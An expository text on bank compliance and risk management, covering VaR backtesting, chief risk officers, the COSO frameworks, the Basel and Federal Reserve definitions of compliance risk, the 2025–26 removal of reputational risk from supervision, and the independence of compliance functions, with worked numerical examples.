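Supervisors backtest the models by comparing each day's VaR with the profit or loss that followed. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) puts a model with up to four exceptions in the green zone, one with five to nine in the yellow zone and one with ten or more in the red zone. Five exceptions raise the multiplier by about 0.4, which would add about $3 million to the capital for the example portfolio.

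The test cannot reliably separate good models from bad ones. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year. A model whose VaR covers only 97% of days has a 37.5% chance of producing six or fewer. In the example, that model's VaR would be $1.88 million instead of $2.33 million. The Committee acknowledged these limits but preferred a clear framework to "a purely judgmental standard".

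According to the OCC, the American rule also let banks leave out exceptions caused by sudden abnormal changes in interest or exchange rates, major political events or natural disasters. These are the events that VaR is worst at capturing, so a bank could pass the test with a model that worked only in ordinary times. Even so, the three zones were still in the Basel Framework, the Committee's current set of standards, in August 2026.

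### The first chief risk officers

James Lam joined GE Capital, General Electric's financial arm, in 1993 and became the first person known to hold the title of chief risk officer. He recalled in Insurance Business' *A risk manager's rise to the C-suite and the boardroom* that he had suggested the title himself and put it on his business card. His job went beyond measuring risk, as he led trading oversight, risk management, finance, IT and operations at GE Capital Markets Services, according to Stanford Law School's *James Lam* page.

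By 2002 about 200 companies worldwide had a CRO at board level, according to The CFO's *Rise of the chief risk officer* (2002). In a survey for the Economist Intelligence Unit's *The evolving role of the CRO* (2005), 45% of respondents said their company had a CRO or an equivalent, and another 24% said theirs planned to appoint one within two years.

In *Organizational responses to risk* (2005), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, examined the spread of the post of chief risk officer. He noted that Lam had modelled the role on the chief information officer, who already looked after information across a whole company.

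Power's wider theory of measurement helps explain why failures did not discredit the new function. Experts devise a way to count something, managers use the figures for control, and then a crisis reveals their flaws. The experts respond by improving the figures and extending them to new areas. Banking regulation followed this pattern, and each extension gave risk officers more work. Supervisors required capital first for credit risk, then for market risk in 1996, and later for operational risk, such as losses from fraud and failed systems.

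Power was uneasy about this growth because it extended the use of numbers into areas he thought belonged to human judgment. He also did not assume that the CRO role would last. "Some of these roles come and go," he said in The CFO's *Ahead of risk or a head of risk?*, giving the chief operating officer as an example.

### Numbers and judgment in Mikes's banks

Anette Mikes tested Power's theory inside banks. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) draws on 75 interviews at two large banks between 2001 and 2005 and 53 at five others between 2006 and 2010. She gave all seven banks invented names.

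Fraser Bank fitted the theory. Until the early 1990s, its treasurer managed market risk and its head of credit made the big lending decisions, both relying largely on experience. The risk officers replaced these methods with models, which they called "more professional". After adopting VaR, they took over most financial risks from the treasury department. They later measured even tax and IT risk, and the bank tied pay to risk-adjusted profit.

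Quantifying risk did not always settle disputes. When a new model assigned more capital to Fraser's fastest-growing business unit, the unit disputed both the method and the motives of the team behind it. After two years the head of the team and his staff left the bank. His successor, a physicist from the same business unit, worked with the most powerful units on a compromise that raised capital charges across the bank, and they all accepted it in 2002.

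Goethebank also calculated VaR, but its risk officers treated the results as signs of a trend. They thought the largest dangers were strategic, such as growing in the wrong market. In one division's risk committee, quantitative reports took 15 to 30 minutes, while discussions of special issues, led by people with relevant experience, took 45 to 90. This approach also had drawbacks. In 2002 the models showed a worsening trend in the insurance division's share portfolio, but managers acted only after the losses had appeared in the accounts.

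The other five banks divided in a similar way. At Banks A, B and C, risk officers built their work around measurement. Banks A and B lost heavily in the financial crisis, and a director at Bank B told Mikes that proposing costly precautions against uncertain dangers had not been his job. At Bank E, risk officers had to approve each large loan. The deputy CRO recalled rejecting a loan to a profitable sugar company because it depended on government subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. But this was a success, and nobody knows how many sound loans risk officers rejected on similar instincts.

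These cases complicate the idea that compliance officers apply rules while risk managers use judgment. At Fraser in the 1990s, risk officers claimed authority because they could measure risk, and they gained power by replacing the judgment of the treasurer and the head of credit with calculation. A compliance officer deciding whether a derivative suited a pension fund had no comparable formula. Risk management still required judgment, since somebody had to choose the model, the data and the multiplier.

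Risk officers could also gain influence through judgment, as they did at Goethebank and Bank E, but they needed other support. Goethebank's board was willing to listen after a series of losses and strategic mistakes, and Bank E's officers could refuse a loan. Bank D's risk officers also relied on judgment. One of them said that during a boom, lending that had been unacceptable two years earlier gradually became normal. The heads of local businesses, whose pay depended on results, had little reason to hold back, and he found it very hard to be the first to object.

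## Internal control and enterprise risk management: the COSO frameworks

Accountants took a third approach to compliance and risk, which grew out of efforts to prevent false accounts. They started from internal control, the procedures that keep a company's work and records in order, such as having a second employee approve every large payment. They treated compliance as one goal of those procedures, and risk assessment as a step towards every goal. If compliance and risk belong to a single process, it is less obvious why a bank should give them to separate departments.

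The main texts come from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private American body sponsored by five associations of accountants, finance executives and auditors. One of these, the Institute of Internal Auditors, later published the Three Lines Model.

### The Treadway inquiry

In June 1985, the same five associations set up an inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting (Grundfest and Berueffy, 1989). James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner, chaired it. The encyclopedia article *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* describes the inquiry as a private-sector response to proposed legislation. The sponsors therefore had some interest in showing that companies could deal with the problem themselves. Fewer than a third of the inquiry's 49 recommendations needed new laws or regulations.

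The National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987) defined fraudulent financial reporting as intentional or reckless conduct that makes a company's financial statements materially misleading. Recording an invented sale would count, but embezzlement and breaches of environmental rules fell outside the definition because they don't necessarily distort the accounts.

The commission tried to measure how common this fraud was and gave up, since nobody knew how many cases had escaped detection. But it found that the pressures and opportunities behind the SEC's enforcement cases existed to some extent in every company. Earlier reforms had concentrated on outside auditors, but the commission thought prevention had to begin with senior managers, who set the tone for everyone else. It wanted them to identify what could lead to fraud in their own company, maintain controls against it and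 enforce a written code of conduct. It also asked its sponsors to develop integrated guidance on internal control, which they did through COSO.

### Compliance as an objective, risk assessment as a component

COSO published that guidance, *Internal Control*, in 1992. It complained that the term meant different things to different people, and offered a common definition. Internal control is a process, carried out by the board, managers and other staff, that gives reasonable assurance of achieving three kinds of objective:

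- effective and efficient operations
- reliable financial reporting
- compliance with applicable laws and regulations.

The process has five components. The control environment is the integrity and competence of the staff and the example their managers set. In risk assessment, managers identify and analyse whatever could prevent them from meeting an objective. Control activities are the procedures that deal with those risks, including approvals, reconciliations and the segregation of duties, which keeps any one employee from handling a whole transaction. Information and communication means getting people the facts they need. Monitoring is how managers and auditors find out whether the other components still work.

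A company needs all five components for each objective, so it has to assess risks to its compliance as well as risks to its profits. Risk has a much wider meaning here than it had on J.P. Morgan's trading floor. The chance that a clerk will forget to report a suspicious transaction is a risk in COSO's sense but doesn't affect value-at-risk.

COSO made the chief executive ultimately responsible for internal control, gave every employee some part in it, and assigned internal auditors to evaluate it. The executive summary mentions neither a head of compliance nor a chief risk officer, although banks already had Bank Secrecy Act officers.

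COSO acknowledged that internal control can fail because people make mistakes, two employees can conspire to get around a control, and senior managers can override the whole system. A company must also weigh the cost of each control against its benefit. COSO considered a strong, active board the best protection against dishonest managers.

### How regulators adopted the framework

The Basel Committee followed COSO's structure in its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), which described sound controls as essential to prudent banking and financial stability. The press release, *The Basle Committee Issues a Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking* (1998), groups the paper's thirteen principles under six headings. The first five correspond to COSO's components, in the same order:

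| COSO, 1992 | Basel Committee, 1998 |
|---|---|
| Control environment | Management oversight and the control culture |
| Risk assessment | Risk recognition and assessment |
| Control activities | Control activities and segregation of duties |
| Information and communication | Information and communication |
| Monitoring | Monitoring activities and correcting deficiencies |
| (none) | Evaluation of internal control systems by supervisory authorities |

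The sixth heading gave supervisors a role, whereas COSO had treated regulators as outsiders who might supply useful information but had no part in a company's control system.

The Basel Committee's core principles for supervisors still listed the 1998 paper as a reference in April 2024, according to Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024). That principle covers internal control and audit, and it also lists the Committee's 2005 paper on compliance. Supervisors thus had a basis for treating compliance as part of internal control, as COSO did, while still expecting banks to have a separate compliance function.

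In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of public companies to report on their controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors to attest to them. The SEC accepted the 1992 framework for these reports, as FM magazine's *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* (2013) notes. This made a voluntary framework a practical standard for reliable financial reporting, one of COSO's three objectives. COSO's 2013 update kept the definition and the five components, according to the IIA's *COSO Internal Control Integrated Framework*, and organised the detail into 17 principles.

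### Risk tied to strategy and value

In 2001 COSO hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to write a second framework, on risk. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) assumes that an organisation exists to create value and must decide how much uncertainty to accept in doing so. Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the process of identifying events that could affect the organisation and keeping its risk within its risk appetite. COSO made all of internal control part of this process.

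It added strategy to the three earlier kinds of objective and expanded the five components to eight. Managers now had to set objectives that fitted the risk appetite, identify events that might help or hinder those objectives, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk. They also had to assess each risk before and after the response.

COSO thought compliance and reporting were within a company's control, so ERM could give reasonable assurance that the company would meet its objectives in those areas. Strategy and operations depend partly on outside events, so for these ERM could only assure the board that it would learn in good time how far the company was succeeding. Chancellor Chandler later made a similar distinction between illegality and business risk in the Citigroup case. But compliance is only partly within a company's control, since an employee can break the law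 despite careful supervision.

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) revised the framework to focus on strategy and performance, and set out five components and 20 principles. James Lam, the first chief risk officer, sat on its advisory council. COSO argued that companies usually asked what might go wrong with a strategy they had already chosen, but should also ask whether the strategy suited their mission and values, and what risks each alternative would bring. COSO said companies lost the most value by neglecting these last two questions, though its executive summary gives no data to support this.

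The revision also gave risk officers a stronger claim to influence. *COSO From Cube to Helix*, from Financial Executives International, one of COSO's sponsors, welcomed the revision for giving risk professionals a place among senior executives and described a shift from preserving value to creating it. A risk officer who helps choose a strategy may find it harder to criticise later.

### Sanctions screening under each framework

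Governments publish sanctions lists of people and companies that banks may not deal with. Banks use software to compare the names on each payment with these lists, and analysts review the close matches. COSO noted in its 2013 text that a company could apply the internal control framework to a single law on commercial arrangements with foreign entities, so the framework fits sanctions screening well.

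Suppose a bank handles payments between European exporters and a trading centre next to a sanctioned country. These payments earn the bank €3 million a year before screening costs.

Under internal control, the bank starts with a given objective, which is to pay no one on the list. The manager of the payments department asks what could cause such a payment. A name might have several spellings, the list might be out of date, or a clerk might release a payment to please a client. The software stops any payment that includes a name similar enough to a listed one. At the current setting, it stops 24,000 payments a year and misses 4 of 100 altered names in a test. A stricter setting would stop 60,000 payments a year and miss one altered name.

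If each review takes 15 minutes and each analyst works 1,500 hours a year, the current setting requires 6,000 hours a year, or four analysts, and the stricter one requires 15,000 hours, or ten analysts. The payments manager runs the process and requires a second analyst to approve each release. Compliance officers advise on the law and test a sample of the decisions, and internal auditors later review the whole arrangement. All of them want to know whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the bank obeys the law.

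Under ERM, the board and the chief executive first ask whether the bank should be in this business. If an analyst costs €80,000 a year, the stricter setting raises the cost of screening from €320,000 to €800,000 and cuts the profit from €2.68 million to €2.2 million. The CRO compares these figures with what the bank could lose from a serious violation, including its access to dollar payments. The bank may also lend to the same exporters and finance their ships, so one investigation could damage several businesses.

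The board could leave the market, pay for the stricter setting, share the business with another bank or continue as before. It might also expand if competitors with weaker screening are leaving. The chief executive is ultimately responsible in both frameworks, but under ERM the people who set the bank's strategy make the main decision instead of the payments and compliance staff.

The board can accept the risk that a well-run screening system will occasionally miss a name, but it cannot knowingly keep a client who is on a sanctions list. A bank that relied only on internal control might screen payments very well for a line of business it should have left. If it considered only its risk appetite, it might start to weigh the penalties for breaking the law against the profit.

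### Applying ERM to compliance

This language problem has divided the two professions. JD Supra's *Compliance Perspectives* reports that risk managers had long relied on COSO's ERM framework, while compliance officers looked to the federal Sentencing Guidelines. The term "risk appetite" greatly concerned compliance officers, who often misunderstood it.

COSO's *Compliance Risk Management* (2020), written by two associations of compliance professionals, tried to reconcile the two approaches. It defined compliance risk broadly, much as the Basel Committee had, to include breaches of contracts, professional standards and internal policies as well as laws. It matched each of the 20 ERM principles with features of an effective compliance programme. For the principle on culture, for instance, these included a code of conduct, training, and pay that takes compliance into account.

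The guidance explains more clearly than the earlier texts how the frameworks relate. Internal control requires a company to have already set its strategy, objectives and risk appetite, while ERM includes setting them. Compliance is part of both. COSO advised senior managers to discuss how risk appetite relates to compliance risk, and to treat obeying the law as a primary business objective in its own right.

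COSO insisted in 2017 that ERM was not a function or department, but the 2020 guidance recommends a separate compliance function that reports to the board, even though managers remain responsible for compliance in their own areas. Representatives of compliance officers wrote the guidance and had an interest in the officers' standing. Their argument that someone has to tell the board when senior managers break the rules is still sensible. A company can therefore manage compliance and risk in one process and still need separate staff for each.

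Each company decides what its compliance function covers. One company may leave accounting rules to its finance department and employment law to human resources, while another involves its compliance officers in both. COSO wanted the compliance function to be ready to step in if the other departments could not or would not manage the risk.

### Paperwork and judgment

The accounting professor Michael Power argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that this approach encourages defensive behaviour. In his view, when risk management grows out of internal control, staff concentrate on process and on "auditable trails of documentation". He distinguished primary risks, such as a false set of accounts, from secondary risks, such as the blame an auditor might receive for missing it. As controls multiply, people spend more time protecting themselves from blame and less on the primary risks.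 Each rule may be reasonable, but together they discourage professionals from giving an honest opinion that could turn out to be wrong.

One of Power's examples was a set of new British rules on money laundering, which the press expected to make accountants and lawyers flood the authorities with reports, mainly to protect themselves. He also mentioned university references, which had become blander and less useful as their writers grew more cautious. He did not measure how common this behaviour was.

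After the financial crisis, Power (2009) applied the criticism directly to ERM in *The risk management of nothing*. He blamed a poor understanding of risk appetite for part of the intellectual failure behind the crisis. He argued that boards and regulators should have seen risk appetite as the outcome of a continuing process that involves values as well as numbers. He also thought ERM followed the "logic of the audit trail" and kept within organisational boundaries, when the danger lay in the connections between institutions.

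Some practitioners also objected to COSO's methods. IRMI's *Why the COSO Frameworks Need Improvement* described the 2004 framework as inherently flawed and argued that COSO should overhaul or remove the evaluation tools that accompanied its work on internal control. The article also credited that work with perhaps more influence on thinking about internal control than any other document.

COSO's texts contain several answers to this criticism. In 2004 COSO called the effectiveness of ERM "a judgment", and in 2013 it said managers could use their judgment to remove ineffective or redundant controls. In 2017 it listed the idea that ERM is a checklist as a misconception about its framework. It also acknowledged that many executives thought risk management and compliance cost too much for what they delivered, and suggested coordinating the work better.

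These answers show what COSO intended, but Power's argument was about how people behave once others inspect their work. An auditor can easily confirm that ten analysts reviewed 60,000 payments, but would find it much harder to confirm that the board thought carefully about whether to stay in the market. Suppose a listed person sets up a new furniture company, whose name is on no list, and uses it to buy aircraft parts. The software lets the payments through and the bank's records are in perfect order, though a banker who knows the region might have wondered why a furniture company was making those purchases.

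Barings might have caught Nick Leeson if it had required documented proof that he no longer monitored his own trading. But AmSouth's records protected its directors even though its compliance programme had failed. Such incentives make it hard to use the freedom that COSO offers, because a manager who removes a useless control may get the blame if something later goes wrong, but takes little personal risk by keeping it.

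## Compliance risk: the 2005 definition and its limits

COSO asked companies to assess the risks to every objective, including obeying the law. In papers from 2003 and 2005, the Basel Committee went further and treated non-compliance as a separate category of risk, like credit risk (the danger that borrowers fail to repay) or market risk. Compliance officers could then describe their work in the same terms as risk managers. But a bank is not allowed to choose how much of the law to break in the way it chooses how much credit risk to take. In 2008 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, argued that compliance risk needed different treatment for this reason.

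### From the 2003 draft to the 2005 text

In 2003, the Basel Committee observed in a draft for comment, *The compliance function in banks*, that managing compliance risk had become a distinct discipline only in the previous few years. Both the draft and the final paper of April 2005 define compliance risk as the risk that a bank will suffer certain harms because it fails to comply with certain norms. In the final paper, the Committee made several changes to the lists of harms and norms.

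| Part of the definition | October 2003 draft | April 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: sanctions | legal or regulatory sanctions | the same |
| Harm: money | financial loss | material financial loss |
| Harm: reputation | loss to reputation | the same |
| Norms: public rules | laws, regulations | laws, regulations, rules |
| Norms: industry standards | standards of good practice | related self-regulatory organisation standards |
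| Norms: codes | codes of conduct | the same |
| Scope | all applicable norms | norms applicable to the bank's banking activities |

The change to industry standards made the definition easier to apply, because people can disagree about what good practice is, but a self-regulatory organisation, such as a stock exchange that makes rules for its members, publishes its standards. The Committee also narrowed the scope. Under the draft, a supervisor or a bank could extend compliance to employment and tax law in general. The final text mentions only tax laws that affect the design of banking products or the advice given to customers.

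The word "material" applies only to financial loss, so even a small fine counts as a sanction. A €40 overcharge that the bank refunds without any fine or publicity would fall outside the definition.

All three harms fall on the bank. A customer's loss of her savings because of bad advice counts under the definition only if the bank is then fined, loses money or suffers damage to its reputation. Many of the rules exist to protect customers, so the definition covers only part of the harm they are meant to prevent.

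The norms extend beyond the law, and in both versions the Committee expected them to cover wider standards of integrity. It did not mention risk limits, which are also internal rules but are the risk managers' responsibility.

### The tasks of the compliance function

The Basel Committee expected compliance staff to do the following:

- advise senior managers on the norms and on changes to them
- educate staff, answer their questions and write manuals and other guidance
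- identify, document and assess compliance risks, including those of new products and new types of customer
- review the bank's procedures and propose amendments
- monitor and test whether the bank complies
- report regularly to senior managers on changes in the risk, breaches and corrective measures
- carry out any duties a statute assigns to them, such as those of an anti-money-laundering officer, and deal with regulators.

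Most of these tasks were already in the draft, but the final version draws more on risk management. Under it, compliance staff should look for ways to measure compliance risk, for example by tracking complaints or irregular payments, and should base their programme on risk. The final version also replaces the draft's "regular and comprehensive" assessment and testing with "sufficient and representative" testing, which means accepting that some breaches will go unnoticed.

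The Committee also made senior managers responsible for managing compliance risk. The compliance function assisted them but had to be independent.

### The Federal Reserve's argument about limits

The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Risk Management Programs and Oversight at Large Banking Organizations* (2008), or SR 08-8, is a letter to its supervisory staff and to some of the banks it supervises. The Federal Reserve endorsed the principles of the 2005 paper and held that the principles of sound risk management are the same for compliance as for other risks. It then explained why one of the main tools of risk management does not transfer. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

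1. A bank can set numerical limits on market and credit risk that reflect its risk appetite, divide them among its businesses and have independent staff monitor them.
2. A bank must comply with the rules that apply to it.
3. Measures of compliance risk are often less meaningful than measures of market and credit risk when a bank adds them together or looks for trends.
4. Therefore a bank cannot set an overall tolerance for compliance risk and allocate it in a similar way.

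The Federal Reserve concluded that large, complex banks need a compliance function that covers the whole firm. Rules on money laundering or privacy apply to many of a bank's businesses at once, and the bank has no system of limits to tie those businesses' separate compliance efforts together. The Federal Reserve generally expected banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have such a function, unless their operations were simple.

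The second premise is persuasive. A lender can expect 2% of its loans to default and charge enough interest to cover the losses, but it can't plan for 2% of its fees to be illegal and set aside money for the fines. Susan Bies, a former Federal Reserve governor and chief risk officer, made a similar point in American Banker's *For Bank Chief Risk Officers, No Room for Error in Compliance*, contrasting compliance with credit scoring and stress tests. According to the article, many people in banking had come to see anything short of a perfect record as a failure.

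But this premise rules out only planned breaches. A board that approves a compliance budget accepts some chance of accidental breaches, as with sanctions screening, whether or not it writes down a figure.

The third premise is a better reason to avoid numerical limits. If a bank records ten late letters and one bribe, the board learns very little from the total of eleven breaches. But it can usefully add the trading desk's possible losses of €20 million and €32 million to get €52 million. Trends in breaches are also hard to interpret, because a fall from 40 recorded breaches to 25 could mean that staff are behaving better or that the compliance officers are testing less.

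### Ranking breaches and risk-based laws

Compliance officers cannot check everything, so they have to rank the risks. Suppose a bank estimates a 2% chance this year of a serious sanctions violation that would cost it €200 million, and a 50% chance of a €200,000 fine for answering complaints late. The expected costs are €4 million and €100,000, so the officers should spend more time on sanctions checks than on complaint deadlines.

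In SR 08-8, the Federal Reserve tells banks to assess the compliance risk of each activity, including the strength of its controls, and to use that assessment to decide how widely and how often to test. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Compliance Risk Assessments* recommends also considering the penalties for non-compliance and how new a product is, since new products are typically riskier.

Officers use this ranking to decide what to check, but it doesn't permit any department to break rules. If a tester finds a late letter, the bank has to correct the problem, however low it ranked. By contrast, a desk that could lose €45 million doesn't have to correct anything if its limit is €50 million. The banking association ProSight (2025) tells banks to align their compliance programmes with their risk appetite. That advice is compatible with the Federal Reserve's argument if banks use their risk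 appetite to decide which businesses to enter and how much to spend on controls.

Ranking breaches by penalty has a drawback that comes from the definition. A breach with a low fine will rank low even when customers lose a lot of money.

Laws against money laundering raise a harder problem for the Federal Reserve's argument, because what they require of a bank depends on the risk. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, expects banks to take stronger measures where the risk is high and lets countries allow simpler ones where it is low. Suppose a bank with 100,000 customers classes 2,000 as high-risk and reviews them every year, and reviews the rest every five years. A money launderer in the larger group might go unnoticed for four years without the bank breaking any rule, provided its classification was reasonable and it had no grounds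 for suspicion.

Here the law requires a bank to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the second premise is still true but no longer supports the conclusion. The argument works better for duties that leave no such choice. For example, once staff suspect a customer, the bank has to file a report on time, and it can't decide that 3% of its reports may be late.

### A plain breach and an unsettled legal question

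The definition easily covers a bank that misses that deadline, as AmSouth did, because the norm is a statute and the likely harm is a sanction. The bank has a compliance risk as soon as its procedures make a late report likely, even if no supervisor ever finds out.

The definition is harder to apply when the law is unclear. Suppose a bank wants to charge customers a fee for repaying loans early, and no court has decided whether consumer law allows it. The fee would bring in €5 million in the first year. The bank's lawyers think there is a 70% chance it is legal. If a court rules against the bank at the end of the year, the bank must refund the €5 million and pay a €4 million fine. The expected gain is 0.7 × €5 million − 0.3 × €4 million = €2.3 million.

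A risk manager might accept this, but a compliance officer would object that there is a 30% chance the bank is taking its customers' money illegally. The rule that a bank must comply doesn't settle the dispute, because both want to comply and neither knows whether charging the fee is legal.

The bank could even cap its earnings from practices of doubtful legality at, say, €10 million a year and divide that amount among its businesses. This limit would be much less reliable than one on market risk, because supervisors can backtest a value-at-risk model, while the lawyers' 70% is an opinion about a single case.

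How the bank classifies its loss may also depend on the verdict. If it loses the case, the refund and the fine result from a failure to comply, so they fall under compliance risk. If it wins after spending €1 million on lawyers, it did not break the law, and the €1 million falls under legal risk. In separate guidance, the Federal Reserve defines legal risk as the potential for lawsuits, unenforceable contracts, legal sanctions or adverse judgments to harm the institution.

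Experts have drawn this boundary in different places. Tortoriello's *Operational Risk Management and Related Issues from a Regulatory and Compliance Perspective* (2008) included failure to comply with the law in legal risk, and treated legal risk as part of operational risk. According to Community Banking Connections' *Inside the Fed's Revisions to Risk Management Guidance*, the Federal Reserve once made compliance risk a subcategory of legal risk and later separated the two.

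A bank has to decide about the fee before it knows which category applies, so it makes sense for lawyers, compliance officers and risk managers to discuss it together. They could also ask the regulator, or wait. Caremark had to pay despite favourable legal advice about its contracts with doctors.

### A lawful product that harms clients

Now suppose the bank sells a savings product whose return depends on share prices. The product is legal, and the bank discloses every charge in the documents. A client who invests €10,000 for five years pays €900 in fees, and most clients would have earned more from an ordinary deposit. A newspaper reports this, and thousands of customers leave the bank.

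In the introduction to the 2005 paper, the Basel Committee warned that a bank that doesn't consider how its actions affect customers may suffer bad publicity and damage to its reputation "even if no law has been broken". But the definition of compliance risk in the paper's next paragraph requires a failure to comply with some norm. If the bank's code of conduct promises to treat customers fairly, the product arguably breaches the code, and the damage to the bank's reputation is a compliance risk. If neither the bank's code nor any industry standard covers the point, the same damage falls outside the definition.

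A bank could therefore reduce its compliance risk on paper by promising its customers less. Industry codes and market conventions limit this tactic, since no single bank writes them. The Committee also asked banks to assess the reputational risk of selling products that are lawful abroad but would not be permitted in their home country.

Some products of this kind turn out to be illegal because American law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Consumer Compliance Outlook tells banks to consider the risk of such practices when they develop and market products. Whether the savings product is unfair or deceptive would be another unsettled legal question. Supervisors later used a separate term, conduct risk, for harm to customers that may not break any rule.

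### The removal of reputational risk in 2025

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that its examiners would no longer consider reputational risk (Federal Reserve, 2025). On 1 October it removed references to this risk from SR 08-8. The letter now defines compliance risk as the risk of regulatory sanctions, fines, penalties or losses from failing to comply with laws, rules, regulations or other supervisory requirements. This definition also omits codes of conduct and the standards of self-regulatory organisations, although the note on the October revision mentions only reputation. The letter still endorses the principles of the Basel Committee's 2005 paper, whose definition included all three.

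The Federal Reserve gave its reasons in a proposed rule, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026). Reputation risk was difficult to quantify and explain, so banks struggled to correct the problems examiners raised. The Federal Reserve also cited concerns that supervisors had misused the idea to make banks turn away lawful customers because of their politics, religion or line of business, a practice known as debanking. It argued that other categories, such as credit, liquidity, operational and legal risk, already covered the real dangers to a bank.

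Difficulty of measurement is a weak reason on its own. The Federal Reserve said much the same about compliance risk in 2008, and concluded that banks should manage it across the whole firm. The worry about debanking is more substantial, since an examiner who cites a bank's reputation can object to almost any unpopular customer. Judging by the Federal Reserve's figures, though, examiners seldom raised reputation in formal findings. Over ten years, the word "reputation" appeared in about 4.6% of its formal demands for correction to bank and savings-and-loan holding companies, and in 1.5% of those to the state-chartered banks it supervises. Many of those mentions may not have concerned debanking.

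Under the revised definition, the savings product creates compliance risk only if it breaches a law or a supervisory requirement; a breach of the bank's own code is no longer enough. If customers withdraw their deposits, the bank may face liquidity risk, the danger of running short of cash. If they sue, it faces legal risk. Risk managers may therefore still notice the danger to the bank, but only if they expect customers to react. Neither category would cover customers who lose money without noticing or who stay with the bank anyway.

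Two other American regulators, the FDIC and the OCC, made a similar change through a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Their examiners may not criticise a bank over public perception for reasons not clearly and directly related to its financial or operational condition, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). The two agencies and the Federal Reserve also removed the term "reputation risk" from 15 joint guidance documents, as Cooley's *Agencies Strip Reputation Risk From Interagency Supervisory Guidance* reports. Sanneh (2026) writes in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that another FDIC and OCC rule made it harder for examiners to formally criticise banks on any grounds, which leaves banks more responsible for managing their own risks.

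Banks may still consider their reputation when they manage their own risks, and the Federal Reserve said it did not intend to affect whether or how they did so. A head of compliance can therefore still oppose the savings product because it would damage the bank's name, but can no longer tell the board that Federal Reserve examiners might object for that reason. Experts in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) insisted that reputation risk was real. They were responding to an OCC report that the nine largest American banks had denied services over reputation risk, and they considered the report politically motivated.

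## Independence: from whom each function must be separate

A head of compliance can oppose a harmful savings product only if the people who profit from it cannot punish or bypass her. Banking authorities therefore expect compliance staff to be independent. In its 2005 paper, the Basel Committee asked for them to be independent of the business lines, the units that earn the bank's money, and separate from internal audit. They may work inside the risk management department, although many people assume that independence means separation from every other department.

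### Compliance inside the risk department

The Basel Committee told banks to organise compliance in a way that suited their own risk management structures. A bank could place compliance within its operational risk team, or keep the two separate and have them cooperate closely. The Committee used "compliance function" to mean the staff who do compliance work, whichever part of the bank they work in.

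The Committee evidently saw compliance as a branch of risk management. Elsewhere in the paper, it called compliance "a core risk management activity" and asked each bank to set out how compliance relates to "other risk management functions".

The two teams often deal with the same event. Suppose a software fault delays 3,000 replies to customers' complaints past a legal deadline. The operational risk manager records the cost of repairs and asks how likely the fault is to recur. The compliance officer records 3,000 breaches and checks whether the bank must tell its regulator. A single team would need to investigate the fault only once, but it might rank problems by cost. If the repairs cost €20,000 and a card fraud cost €2 million in the same month, the team could put off dealing with the late replies for a long time, although the bank has a legal duty to send them on time.

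The Committee's rules on reporting lines also treat risk managers differently from business managers. Compliance officers in business units need to report to the head of compliance as well as to their unit's managers. Those in an independent support unit, such as the legal, financial control or risk management department, may not need to, as long as the unit cooperates closely with the head of compliance. This makes sense because a sales manager loses revenue when a compliance officer blocks a sale, and a risk manager does not.

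To keep compliance separate from internal audit, the Committee wanted banks to document which tests each group performs. It also wanted auditors to pass on any findings that concern compliance. Compliance officers may still ask auditors to help with an investigation, but an auditor who has helped is badly placed to judge how well the compliance officers ran it. The Committee did not address this problem.

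Compliance officers therefore need to be separate from the people they check and from the people who check them. Risk managers usually belong to neither group, but they also have rules to follow, including the supervisor's conditions for using a value-at-risk model. If compliance officers who work for the chief risk officer suspected that his staff had changed the model without the supervisor's approval, they would have to investigate their own superior's department. Under the 2005 paper, they would have the right to do so and to take the result directly to the board, but using that right would take some courage.

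### The four elements of independence

The first of the Basel Committee's four elements of independence is formal status. The bank should set out the compliance function's role and powers in a document and send it to all staff. The document should include the function's right to obtain information, other employees' duty to supply it, and the function's right to investigate possible breaches and disclose the findings. A compliance officer who wants to read a trader's messages can then cite the document instead of asking the trader's boss for permission.

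Second, the bank should have a head of compliance, who need not belong to senior management. A head who is a senior manager should have no direct responsibility for a business line. Otherwise, she should report to a senior manager who has no such responsibility. The bank should tell its board and its supervisor when a head of compliance takes up or leaves the post, and give the reasons for a departure. An international bank should also notify the supervisors of the countries where it has local heads of compliance.

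The third element is freedom from conflicts of interest. The Committee preferred compliance staff to work only on compliance, but recognised that this might not be possible in small banks, small business units and local subsidiaries. In a branch with twelve employees, for example, the compliance officer might also organise staff training, but she should not approve loans, because she would then have to check her own decisions.

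The last element is access to information and people. Compliance officers may, on their own initiative, speak to any employee and read any record they need for their work. They may also call in specialists from inside or outside the bank. They should be able to report possible breaches to senior managers without fear of retaliation. They normally report to senior management but may go directly to the board or one of its committees when necessary. The Committee added that the board or one of its committees may find it useful to meet the head of compliance at least once a year.

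The rules on pay belong to the third element. A compliance officer's pay should not depend on the results of the business line she checks, but the Committee generally accepted pay linked to the results of the whole bank. Suppose an officer has a €20,000 bonus that rises and falls in proportion to profit, and she wants to block a sale that would earn €1 million. Blocking it would cost her 10% of her bonus, or €2,000, if the bonus depends on a desk that earns €10 million a year, but only €10 if it depends on a bank that earns €2 billion.

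The second arrangement protects her much less when the doubtful practice is a large part of the bank's business. If the bank earns €400 million of its €2 billion from a fee that may be illegal, stopping the fee would cost her €4,000. Compliance officers at small banks with few products face the same problem.

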